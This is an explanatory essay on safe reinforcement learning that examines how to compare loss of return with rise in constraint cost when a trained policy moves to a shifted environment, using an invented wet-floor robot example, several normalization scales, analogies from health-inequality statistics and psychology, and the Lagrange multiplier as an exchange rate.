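# Comparing reward loss with cost violation on a common scale in safe reinforcement learning

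## Return, cost and what it means for one to degrade more

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures danger or harm. The aim is then to get a high total reward while keeping the total cost below some limit.

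Engineers often train such an agent in one environment and use it in another. A robot learns in a simulator and then walks on a real floor, or a dosing program learns on one simulated patient and then treats others. The new environment never matches the old one exactly, and the agent usually does worse in it. It may collect less reward and incur more cost. Some researchers suspect that safety degrades more than competence does. Whether they are right depends partly on how agents behave and partly on what "more" means when reward measures progress towards a goal and cost counts unsafe moments.

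### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed and the positions of nearby obstacles. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning a wheel. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A reward function and a cost function each assign a number to an action taken in a state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which in practice is usually a neural network.

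Let a policy π run for an episode, and add up the rewards and the costs separately. The first total is the return and the second is the cost return. Write R(π) and C(π) for their averages over many episodes. The problem is then to

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. Theoretical papers often give later steps less weight than earlier ones, while benchmark studies tend to use plain sums.

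Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, gives a concrete example of what the symbols stand for. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), robots drive to goals, press buttons and push boxes on a floor scattered with hazards and fragile objects. A robot earns reward for moving towards its goal and for reaching it. It incurs a cost of 1 on every step in which it does something unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a robot may act unsafely on 2.5% of steps, on average. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) still uses a cost limit of 25.

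Reward and cost conflict in these tasks, since otherwise the cost limit would have no effect. The simplest example is the velocity tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym. The robot earns more reward by moving faster, but it violates the safety constraint if it moves too fast.

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping reward and cost as separate totals, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, because nobody knows in advance which penalty produces the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. A limit on the total cost states the requirement directly. This is a good reason for the design, but it makes the two totals harder to compare. The model contains no rate at which reward trades against cost, because its designers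 were trying to avoid choosing one.

Cost return is also a coarse measure of safety. The constraint applies to an average, so an agent can meet it and still have many bad episodes. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a simulated car under such a constraint, its mean cost was slightly below the limit, but single episodes often exceeded the limit and some had more than twice the allowed cost. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, also object that the total hides how the cost arose, because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard 25 separate times scores the same as one that drives into the middle and stays there for 25 steps.

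### Nominal and shifted environments

A policy's nominal environment is the one it was trained in. A shifted environment differs from it in some respect, and the policy runs there without retraining. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulator with its default physics and then ran them with altered physics, for example by changing the length of the pole that an agent has to swing upright on a moving cart.

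*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about moving policies from simulators to robots, models the simulator and the real world as having the same states, actions, reward function and cost function but different transition rules. Hitting a wall incurs the same cost in both, but the same braking action may stop the robot in one and let it hit the wall in the other. Since C(π) is an average over the episodes that actually occur, it changes when the transition rule changes. The same policy can therefore meet its cost limit in the simulator and exceed it in the real world.

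Write R0 and C0 for the return and cost return in the nominal environment, and R1 and C1 for the same quantities in the shifted one. Degradation is then

- R0 − R1 for return, and
- C1 − C0 for cost.

The order of subtraction differs for return and cost so that a positive number means worse performance on both measures. Either number can also be zero or negative. For example, a robot with a weakened motor may run more slowly and lose reward but break its speed limit less often than before.

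### Three readings of the claim

The suspicion that safety degrades more than competence takes several forms in the literature. Mankowitz and colleagues designed one of their training methods for domains in which shifts should have a "significantly larger effect on constraint satisfaction than on the return". Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that in simulated diabetes care, policies that satisfy their constraints in training frequently violate safety requirements on unseen patients. They call this a "safety generalization gap" and add that earlier work on generalization had measured mainly reward. These claims differ, and "safety degrades more" could mean at least three things.

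The most literal reading of "cost degrades more than reward" is that C1 − C0 is a bigger number than R0 − R1. But the two numbers have different units, and the unit of reward is arbitrary. If every reward in the environment is multiplied by ten, the same policy is still the best one and the robot makes the same movements, but R0 − R1 is ten times as large. The comparison can therefore reverse even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed. (Training algorithms can be sensitive to the scale of the reward even though the ideal solution is not. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a correction for this reason.) To make the comparison meaningful, one must first divide each change by some quantity in its own unit, and there are several candidates.

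Cost degrades proportionally more than return if it rises by a greater percentage than return falls. Percentages have no units, so they allow the two changes to be compared directly. Researchers already use them to combine reward and cost for other purposes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) scores algorithms by the percentage drop in cost for each one-percent drop in reward, relative to an agent trained without constraints. No shift of environment is involved, but the same arithmetic applies. The measure calls for some caution because a successful safe policy has a small C0 by design, and small starting values make for large percentages. For example, a policy that goes from one unsafe step per episode to three has a 200% increase in cost.

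"Cost degrades more" could also mean that cost becomes unacceptable before return does as the shift grows. Suppose the pole on the cart gets gradually longer. At some length, the cost return rises above the highest level anyone would accept. At some length, perhaps a different one, the return falls below the lowest level at which the agent is still worth using. This reading judges reward and cost by separate standards, so it never compares them directly. Of the three readings, it is probably the closest to what an operator wants to know, and it is the closest to the wording of Kwon and colleagues. But it needs two acceptable levels, and the constrained Markov decision process supplies only one.

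Different readings of "degrade more" can lead to different conclusions. For example, a policy's cost return might rise from 2 to 6 under a limit of 25, while its return falls from 800 to 300. Cost has tripled and return has dropped by less than two thirds, so cost has the larger proportional change. Yet the policy is still well within its safety limit, while the drop in return may well have made it useless.

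### A limit on one side only

The problem statement includes a limit on cost but no minimum for return, which is only to be maximized, so no return is low enough to count as failure. An operator could add a minimum, but published problems seldom include one.

Ray and colleagues defend this difference in treatment by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, marked by the limit, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. Similarly, one of their rules for ranking agents places every agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. An agent with a return of 100 and a cost of 24 therefore ranks above one with a return of 800 and a cost of 26. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) similarly consider arriving late and hitting an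 obstacle to be incomparable losses for a self-driving car.

The ranking rule is a reasonable statement of priorities, but it does not settle which quantity degraded more. Under the rule, any violation outweighs any loss of return, so safety comes out worse whenever cost exceeds the limit by any amount. How much that matters depends on where the limit came from. Ray and colleagues describe it as a number that a human selects. Stooke and colleagues point out that a constraint may already include a safety margin, and that practical settings often allow some violation in exchange for reward. Moving from 24 to 26 makes little difference if the limit of 25 is just a round number in a benchmark, but an equally small step could be all that matters if the limit marks the dose at which a drug becomes toxic.

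Training tends to push cost up to the limit d. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If some policy satisfies the constraint, but no policy with the highest possible return does, then every best policy under the constraint has a cost return of exactly d.

The proof works by mixing policies. If the cost limit is 25, a cautious policy might have a return of 700 and a cost of 15, and a reckless one a return of 900 and a cost of 115. Using the cautious policy in nine episodes out of ten and the reckless one in the tenth gives an average return of 720 and an average cost of 25. The mixture satisfies the constraint and has a higher return than the cautious policy. In the finite models that the theorem covers, a single policy with the same averages always exists, so the cautious policy was not optimal. The same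 argument rules out any policy that leaves part of its cost allowance unused. Liu and colleagues derive a closely related result and conclude that the optimal policy is vulnerable because it sits on the safety boundary.

Real training only approximates this. Lagrangian methods, a common family of algorithms, subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows while cost is above the limit and shrinks while cost is below it. Stooke and colleagues compare this to a control system such as a thermostat, with the limit as the set temperature. Pursuing reward pushes cost up with a strength that can change as the agent learns, so the penalty has to keep adjusting. Cost oscillates and overshoots the limit, as temperature does with a badly tuned thermostat. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also report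 that training is often unstable near the limit. Fan and colleagues note that standard gradient-based methods often settle below it. A trained policy therefore need not sit exactly on the boundary, but there is good reason to expect many to be close to it.

Cost therefore starts closer to an unacceptable level than return does. A policy with C0 = d violates its constraint if a shift raises its cost at all, whereas a drop in return from 800 to 799 violates no constraint. When researchers report that a policy violated its safety limit in a shifted environment but still performed its task, there are two possible explanations. The shift may have damaged hazard avoidance more than it damaged pursuit of the goal, or it may have damaged both a little when only cost was close to a limit. To tell which, we need the sizes of both changes and a way to compare them.

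### An invented policy

In a made-up example, a policy trained on a dry floor is then run on a wet one. Episodes last 1,000 steps and return cannot exceed 1,000, as in the tasks of Mankowitz and colleagues. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the cost limit is 25, as in Safety Gym.

| | Nominal environment | Shifted environment | Official bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 800 | 680 | at most 1,000 possible |
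| Unsafe steps per episode | 20 | 50 | at most 25 allowed |

In the nominal environment, the policy satisfies the safety constraint, with its cost slightly below the limit. On the wet floor, it loses 120 points of return and takes 30 more unsafe steps per episode. No one has specified a minimum acceptable return. Did the policy's task performance or its safety degrade more?

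## Ways to normalize a change, and when they disagree

On the wet floor, the hypothetical policy lost 120 points of return and took 30 more unsafe steps per episode. We can put these changes on a common scale by dividing the return loss by s and the cost rise by t. The normalized return loss is then (R0 − R1)/s, and the normalized cost rise is (C1 − C0)/t.

The table below applies five scales to the example, with two added assumptions. The lowest return the operator would accept is 700. Across single episodes in the nominal environment, the standard deviation is 40 for return and 20 for cost return.

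| Scale | Divisor for return | Divisor for cost | Return degrades by | Cost degrades by | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range scale | Highest minus lowest possible return (1,000) | Highest minus lowest possible cost return (1,000) | 0.12 | 0.03 | Return |
| Relative change | R0 (800) | C0 (20) | 0.15 | 1.5 | Cost |
| Limit multiple | None | d (25) | None | 1.2 | No comparison |
| Headroom | R0 minus lowest acceptable return (100) | d − C0 (5) | 1.2 | 6 | Cost |
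| Standard deviations | Nominal standard deviation (40) | Nominal standard deviation (20) | 3 | 1.5 | Return |

The robot's behavior is the same in every row, but return degrades more than cost on two of the scales and less on two others. The comparison therefore depends on the assumptions behind each scale.

### What each scale takes for granted

On the range scale, return fell by 12 points out of 100 and cost rose by 3. An advantage of this scale is that arbitrary features of the reward don't affect the result. If we multiply every reward by ten, or add a fixed amount to the return of every episode, the drop in return is still 12 points.

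The range scale, however, assumes that going from 0 to 1,000 unsafe steps is exactly as bad as going from full return to none. The result also depends on which values count as possible. A robot with 1,000 unsafe steps has spent its whole episode in a hazard, and even an agent trained without regard to cost may never do that. If the highest-cost policy anyone has trained takes 115 unsafe steps, and we use 115 as the top of the range, then cost rose by 26 points rather than 3 and degraded more than return. The conclusion changes once the top of the cost range drops below 250 steps.

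Relative change divides each change by its starting value, so it can be calculated without knowing the ranges of return and cost. By this measure, return fell by 15% and cost rose by 150%. Comparing the two percentages means treating equal percentages as equally serious, whatever the starting values. Going from 20 unsafe steps to 50 would then be as bad as going from 200 to 500, and both would be as bad as losing 150% of the return, which is impossible while returns stay positive.

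The limit multiple applies only to cost. Return has no limit, so researchers who use this scale need a different one for return. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data, puts return on a range scale from 0 to 100 and divides cost by its limit. If the extreme returns are 0 and 1,000, the invented policy's return score falls by 12, from 80 to 68, and its cost score rises by 1.2, from 0.8 to 2. The two scores work well for comparing algorithms on return, or on cost, but they have no common unit, so the sizes of these changes don't show which degraded more. The fall in the return score is ten times the rise in the cost score here, but it would be a tenth of the rise if the return score ran from 0 to 1.

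Headroom is the only one of the five scales that compares both return and cost with acceptable performance. The policy lost 1.2 times the 100 points of return it had to spare, and used 6 times the 5 unsafe steps it had to spare. A result above 1 means performance has become unacceptable, so the robot fails on both. If the damage grew in proportion to the wetness of the floor, the robot would fail on safety first, because cost would pass its limit one sixth of the way from dry to wet, while return would fall to 700 five sixths of the way.

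Cost loses more headroom than return for any minimum return below 780, so the operator's choice of 700 matters less than it might seem. But the result depends heavily on the nominal cost. If the policy had started at 24 unsafe steps instead of 20, the same rise of 30 steps would have been 30 times its headroom. At 25, the headroom would be zero and the ratio undefined. Training tends to push cost up to the limit, where the headroom scale is least stable.

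The last row expresses each change as a multiple of the standard deviation between episodes. This scale is useful for judging whether someone who watches a few episodes would notice a difference. But it assumes that changes matter in proportion to how unusual they are, which makes an erratic policy look robust. If each step had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, the average would still be 20 unsafe steps, but the standard deviation would be about 4.4. A rise of 30 steps would then be 6.8 standard deviations, and cost would have degraded more than return. Cost degrades less in the table only because the unsafe steps come in clusters, with few in most episodes and dozens in some.

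### When the range scale and relative change disagree

The range scale and relative change are probably the two most natural choices, and we can say exactly when they disagree. Let a be the loss of return and b the rise in cost, both on the range scale. Let r0 and c0 be the nominal return and cost as fractions of their ranges, with zero as the lowest possible value of each. For the invented policy, a = 0.12, b = 0.03, r0 = 0.8 and c0 = 0.02.

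The relative change in return is then a/r0, and the relative change in cost is b/c0. Suppose that a is larger than b, so that return degraded more on the range scale. Relative change gives the opposite answer if

b/c0 > a/r0.

Multiplying both sides by r0/b gives

a/b < r0/c0.

So if a exceeds b, a reversal occurs exactly when a/b is below r0/c0. Here a/b is 4 and r0/c0 is 40, so the condition holds.

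If cost degrades more on the range scale, relative change disagrees only if return degrades more in relative terms, which requires a/b to be above r0/c0. Since a/b is less than 1 in this case, r0 must be smaller than c0, so the policy must be closer to the highest possible cost than to the highest possible return. No one would call such a policy safe or competent. For policies worth testing, then, when the two scales disagree, return nearly always degrades more on the range scale and cost degrades more in relative terms.

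Disagreements are common because safe policies have a low nominal cost. A policy that meets a limit of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps has c0 of at most 0.025. If its return is 80% of the maximum, r0/c0 is at least 32. The drop in return, as a fraction of its range, must therefore be more than 32 times the rise in cost, as a fraction of its own range, before the relative change in return is the larger one. If training lowers the nominal cost to 2 unsafe steps, the factor is 400.

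A return that stays above zero cannot fall by more than 100%, whereas a cost of 20 can rise by 4,900% before every step is unsafe. Once cost has more than doubled, its relative change is larger than the return's, even if the robot no longer earns any reward.

The percentage increase in unsafe steps also has a ceiling for unsafe policies. A policy that takes 500 unsafe steps in the nominal environment can at most double that number. With 200 nominal unsafe steps, the same 30 extra steps are only a 15% increase, equal to the percentage loss of return. A policy that was never safe can therefore look robust. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues describe the same effect in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (2007), which uses data on poor and rich people in 43 low- and middle-income countries. In Niger, the poor-to-rich ratio of child mortality was only 1.3, but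 they warn against taking this as an achievement, because 303 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five and the ratio could not have been very high.

Brauen, Erpf and Wasem (2020), in *On Absolute and Relative Change*, study a family of measures that divide the change by the starting value raised to a power λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the absolute change, and λ = 1 gives the relative change. They suggest λ = 1/2 as a natural midpoint and illustrate it with the sales of a company's five channels. The channel that grew from 80 units to 135 ranks first at the midpoint, although it ranks first in neither absolute nor relative growth.

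For the invented policy's range-scaled values, the measure is 0.12/0.8^λ for return and 0.03/0.02^λ for cost. The two are equal when 40^λ = 4, which gives a λ of about 0.38. Return degraded more at smaller values of λ, and cost degraded more at larger ones. At the midpoint, λ = 0.5, the measure is 0.13 for return and 0.21 for cost. Choosing λ is as much a judgment as choosing a scale was, and Brauen and colleagues write that the choice depends heavily on the context. The measure also depends, like the range scale, on what counts as the highest possible cost.

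### Negative returns, zero costs and logarithms

Relative change has a more basic problem when applied to return, because the zero of return is usually arbitrary. Suppose the designers had penalized the robot for its distance from the goal instead of rewarding its progress, and every episode's return came out exactly 1,000 points lower. The policy's return would then go from −200 to −320. Dividing the loss of 120 by the nominal return of −200 gives a loss of −60%, which would mean an improvement. Dividing by the absolute value corrects the sign, but the loss is now 60% rather than 15%. If the designers had instead added a bonus of 1 point per step to the original reward, return would have gone from 1,800 to 1,680, a loss of 6.7%. In episodes of fixed length, such constants do not affect which policy is best.

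Returns near zero are worse still. A fall from 10 to −110 is also a loss of 120 points, and it comes to 1,200%.

In *When the technical is also normative*, a review of measures of health inequality, Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022) explain the underlying rule. On a ratio scale, such as weight, zero means none of the quantity, and all arithmetic is valid. On an interval scale, convention fixes the zero point, so differences are meaningful but ratios of values are not. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A count of unsafe steps is on a ratio scale, but return generally isn't, unless the task supplies a natural zero, such as the number of parcels a robot has delivered. So "return fell by 15%" partly reflects how someone wrote the reward function, unlike "cost rose by 150%", which describes the robot's behavior. Dividing by a difference of returns, as the range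 scale and the headroom scale do, avoids this problem.

Cost has a true zero, which a policy reaches when it takes no unsafe steps in the nominal environment. Safety engineers want such a policy, but relative change in cost is undefined for it. Adding a small constant to every cost makes the change computable, but the result then depends mostly on the constant. A rise from 0 to 3 unsafe steps is a 300% increase if the constant is 1 and a 3,000% increase if it is 0.1. Liu and colleagues add such a constant to their cost score for tasks where the cost limit is zero.

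Dividing by a very small value causes nearly as much trouble as dividing by zero. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (Kirkby, Antiporta and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 measures of inequality on vaccination data from 92 countries. In Afghanistan, the share of children who had received no dose of a basic vaccine ranged from 0.7% in one region to 82.4% in another, a ratio of more than 100. Yet on a measure that accounted for every region and its population, 18 countries were more unequal than Afghanistan. An average of percentage changes over many safe reinforcement learning tasks has the same weakness, because the tasks with the smallest nominal costs can dominate it.

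Logarithms avoid some of the awkwardness of percentages. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, begin with two goods that cost 200 and 250 marks. The second is 25% more expensive than the first, but the first is only 20% cheaper than the second. Percentages also don't add up, since two 5% rises in a row make 10.25%. They prove that the log change, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old one, is the only measure of relative change that adds up over successive steps and agrees with ordinary percentages when changes are small. It is also symmetric, so a rise and the fall that undoes it have the same size.

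Symmetry matters here because return degrades by falling and cost degrades by rising. Percentages make rises look larger, since a fall can't exceed 100%. Suppose return drops from 800 to 200 while cost goes from 20 to 60. Return fell by 75% and cost rose by 200%, so cost degraded more in percentage terms. In log changes, return degraded more, by 1.39 against 1.10 for cost, because it fell by a factor of four while cost rose by a factor of three. The log change seems fairer. For the invented policy it gives 0.16 for return and 0.92 for cost, so cost still degraded more, but by a factor of less than six instead of ten.

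The log change is defined only for positive values, and it goes to infinity as the nominal cost approaches zero. Tornqvist and colleagues illustrate their proposal with Finland's foreign trade, which went from a surplus of 2,868 million marks in 1978 to a deficit of 615 million in 1979. They give percentage and log changes for exports and imports but leave the entry for the balance blank. The entry for a return that crosses zero should also be left blank.

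### Counting successes or counting failures

So far we have measured cost as the number of unsafe steps. We could equally have counted safe steps and measured return as its shortfall from the maximum.

| | Nominal environment | Shifted environment | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 800 | 680 | −15% |
| Shortfall from maximum return | 200 | 320 | +60% |
| Unsafe steps | 20 | 50 | +150% |
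| Safe steps | 980 | 950 | −3.1% |

The two numbers in each pair of rows always add up to 1,000, so they contain the same information, but their relative changes differ. If we count successes for both task and safety, return fell by 15% and safe steps by 3.1%, so task performance degraded about five times as much as safety. Safety degraded two and a half times as much as task performance if we count failures instead, because the shortfall grew by 60% and unsafe steps by 150%. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning conventionally count successes for the task and failures for safety, which produces the 15% and 150% in the first table. The opposite convention would produce 60% and 3.1%.

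Log changes have the same defect, because the change is 0.03 if one counts safe steps and 0.92 if one counts unsafe steps. The range scale does not, since a change of 30 steps out of 1,000 is 3 points either way.

Medical statisticians have long known this problem. In 1958, the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked whether a treatment's effect on the risk of death should be reported as a ratio of death rates or a ratio of survival rates. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, points out that the usual choice, the ratio of death rates, depends on which outcome one names and can also predict impossible results. For example, the wet floor multiplied the invented policy's unsafe steps by 2.5. Applying that factor to a policy with 500 unsafe steps on a dry floor gives a prediction of 1,250 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 steps.

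The ratio of safe steps does not give such an absurd result. The wet floor multiplied safe steps by 0.97, so a policy with 500 safe steps would keep about 485. This ratio would hold for every policy if the floor made the robot slip on about 3% of the steps that would otherwise have been safe. Sheps preferred to count survivors in this way for harmful exposures. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) show in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that her preferred ratio stays stable between groups of patients under certain biological conditions.

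The choice between 3.1% and 150% is therefore not always arbitrary. If the shift turns a fixed share of safe steps into unsafe ones, 3.1% carries over to other policies. If it makes every visit to a hazard last two and a half times as long, 150% carries over instead, at least while visits are rare. Choosing between them requires knowing something about the mechanism, which a table of average costs doesn't show. Even with a cost figure that holds across policies, we would still need a way to compare it with return.

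Researchers who compare the health of rich and poor people face the same problem. Houweling and colleagues found that poor women in Brazil were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, while for the same births, rich women were 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one. The choice of ratio also affects how countries rank. When the researchers ranked countries by the ratio for the good outcome and again by the ratio for the bad one, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for vaccination and −0.47 for attendance at birth. For attendance, countries that looked relatively equal by one ratio tended to look unequal by the other.

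The vaccination data of Kirkby and colleagues contain a reversal much like that of the invented policy. The study compared urban and rural areas by the share of children who had received three doses of the vaccine and the share who had received none, which don't add up to 100% because some children have had one or two doses. Across the countries, three-dose coverage was typically 2.3 percentage points higher in urban areas and the no-dose share was 1.2 points lower, so the absolute gap in coverage was about twice as large. In relative terms, urban coverage was only 3% higher, while the no-dose share was 24% lower. The order reverses because coverage is usually high and the no-dose share usually low, just as return is high and cost low for a good policy.

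One might avoid the problem by using only measures that give the same answer for successes and failures. Some measures have what health economists call the mirror property, which means that inequality in health and inequality in ill health are equal in size and opposite in sign. *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* shows that conclusions about changes over time don't depend on whether one measures health or ill health if the measure has this property, but they can if one judges inequality in relative terms. According to *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality*, requiring the same ranking either way severely restricts the choice of measures.

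The odds ratio is one relative measure that shows the same size of change whether we count successes or failures. The odds of a safe step are the number of safe steps divided by the number of unsafe ones. They fell from 49 on the dry floor to 19 on the wet floor, a factor of 2.6, and the odds of an unsafe step rose by the same factor. If we treat return as a share of its maximum, its odds fell from 4 to 2.1, a factor of 1.9, so cost degraded more on this scale. In a letter on health inequality, Popham notes this advantage of odds ratios but warns that they have drawbacks. For example, they approximate the ratio of two risks only when the event is rare. Odds are also harder to justify for return, because 800 points out of 1,000 is not a probability.

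*Writing about health inequality* (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both an absolute and a relative version of any summary measure, along with the overall level. For safe reinforcement learning, that would mean reporting R0, R1, C0 and C1 next to any percentage, with the cost limit and episode length. Readers could then calculate most of the scales in this section themselves.

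### Any ordering is possible

If return and cost both get worse, rescaling them separately can make either change the larger one. This holds beyond the particular scales discussed so far, so a better scale would not settle their disagreements.

The rescalings only have to be increasing, meaning that a higher value always gets a higher number. We can put return and cost on scales from 0 to 1 and require every rescaling to leave 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, which rules out merely changing the units. If neither change covers its whole range, we can rescale return so that the interval between R1 and R0 fills 98% of its scale, and rescale cost so that the interval between C0 and C1 fills only 2%. Return has then degraded by 0.98 and cost by 0.02. Stretching the cost interval and shrinking the return interval gives the opposite result. The argument uses no fact about the policy except that both measures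 got worse, so it works for all such data.

No one would seriously use such a contrived scale, but for the invented policy even a square root is enough to reverse the comparison. The square root of the return fraction goes from 0.894 to 0.825, a loss of 0.070. The square root of the cost fraction goes from 0.141 to 0.224, a rise of 0.082. Cost now degrades more, although return degraded much more before we applied the square root to both.

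The true importance of cost could plausibly be curved in this way. For a robot that works near people, going from no collisions to one may matter far more than going from 50 to 51. The importance of return may be curved as well, for example if a delivery robot that completes fewer than half its rounds is no better than having no robot. I know of no purely mathematical reason to prefer one curve over another, so a researcher defending a scale would have to argue that equal distances on it are equally important to someone.

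*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) gives a version of this result in psychology. In its example, people in two conditions recall items after 5 seconds or after 20, and the probability of a correct answer falls further in the second condition than in the first. The experimenter cares about the quality of the information in memory, and the probability of a correct answer is an unknown increasing function of that quality. The larger drop therefore doesn't establish that people forget faster in the second condition. Loftus draws four possible curves for the function. Forgetting is faster in the second condition under two of them, equally fast under another, and slower under the last. The only interaction that holds under every increasing curve is a crossover, in which the condition with the higher probability of a correct answer at 5 seconds has the lower one at 20.

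Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving 10 kilometres per hour faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60. From a questionnaire and a survey of textbooks and articles, they conclude that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus described it.

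Loftus had one measured quantity and one unknown curve. Comparing return with cost involves two of each, so even fewer conclusions hold. His four data points lie on a common axis, where a crossover is visible, but return and cost have no common axis until someone supplies an exchange rate or some other link between them.

Ways of normalizing a change can disagree even when only one quantity is involved, such as when researchers ask which of two algorithms lost more safety. Suppose one algorithm's cost rises from 5 to 15 and another's from 20 to 35. The second has the larger absolute increase (15 versus 10), but the first has the larger percentage increase (200% versus 75%). If both had started from the same cost, the one that ended higher would have degraded more on any scale that increases with cost.

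Economists face this problem when they use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of a policy such as a higher minimum wage. They compare the change in places that adopted the policy with the change in places that did not. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that average outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. If the groups start at different levels, trends that are parallel in dollars will generally not be parallel in logarithms. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the assumption holds on every increasing scale only if the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average, meets a parallel condition. This essentially requires that the groups be comparable as if by random assignment, that their outcomes without the policy be stable over time, or that the population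 be a mixture of people of these two sorts. A 2022 review, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, concludes that these conditions are unlikely to hold in most settings where economists use the method.

Data can sometimes rule the condition out. Roth and Sant'Anna tested it on American wages by estimating how many people in states that raised their minimum wage would have earned each wage without the increase. For 2007 to 2015, the estimated number of workers was negative at wages of roughly 5 to 7 dollars an hour, which is impossible, so the condition must fail. For 2010 to 2015, they could not reject it.

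Whole distributions matter in safe reinforcement learning too, because return and cost return are averages over episodes. Applying an increasing function to the average cost preserves the direction of a change, but applying it to each episode's cost before averaging can reverse that direction. Suppose a policy takes 20 unsafe steps in every nominal episode. In the shifted environment, it takes none in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 5%. Its average cost rises from 20 to 50, as on the wet floor, but the average square root of its cost falls from 4.5 to 1.6. The policy looks safer on that scale because the square root gives little weight to the rare episodes in which every step was unsafe.

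## Two scales from theory: the price of a constraint and the worst-case bound

Rescaling return and cost separately can produce any ordering, so comparing them requires something that relates the two. Theory offers two candidates. The first is a price for cost in units of return, which comes from solving a constrained problem. The second is a theorem that bounds how much return and cost can each change when the environment changes, which might show that one is more exposed than the other.

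### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Many algorithms for constrained problems work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The Lagrangian is the return minus λ for every unit of cost above the limit. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) calls a penalty coefficient, cannot be negative.

To see why λ is a price, suppose that π* is the best policy that meets the limit, that it uses its whole cost allowance, and that it also maximizes the Lagrangian for some λ. The penalty on π* is then zero, so every other policy π satisfies

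R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) ≤ R(π*),

which we can rearrange to

R(π) ≤ R(π*) + λ(C(π) − d).

Loosening the limit by one unit raises the best return by at most λ, and tightening it by one unit lowers the best return by at least λ. Where the best return changes smoothly with the limit, λ is therefore its slope, the return gained per unit of extra allowed cost.

The cautious policy described earlier had a return of 700 and a cost of 15, and the reckless one had a return of 900 and a cost of 115. If these two policies and their mixtures are the only options, the best return is 720 at a cost limit of 25 and 722 at a limit of 26, so λ is 2.

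All this requires that a suitable λ exists. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. Their proof relies on mixing policies, which also shows that each extra unit of allowed cost raises the best achievable return by no more than the one before. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the multiplier is the slope of the best achievable return plotted against the allowed cost.

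λ has the right units for an exchange rate between cost and reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes λ ten times as large, so comparing R0 − R1 with λ(C1 − C0) gives the same result. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), which sets a minimum for reward and penalizes cost, describes the multiplier at convergence as "exactly the desired trade-off between reward and cost".

### Penalized return and the break-even rate

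Let k be an exchange rate, the number of units of return that we treat as equal to one unit of cost. Penalized return is

R − k × max(0, C − d).

The maximum sets the overshoot to zero when cost is below the limit, so penalized return, unlike the Lagrangian, gives a policy no bonus for lowering its cost further.

The invented policy has a penalized return of 800 on the dry floor and 680 − 25k on the wet one, where its 50 unsafe steps exceed the limit by 25. The total drop is 120 + 25k, and cost accounts for more of it than return does if k is above the break-even rate of 120/25 = 4.8. If we instead penalize the whole rise from 20 to 50 unsafe steps, the break-even rate is 120/30 = 4. The rates differ because penalized return ignores the five steps between 20 and 25. At a rate of 4.5, the two calculations give opposite answers about whether cost or return accounts for more of the drop.

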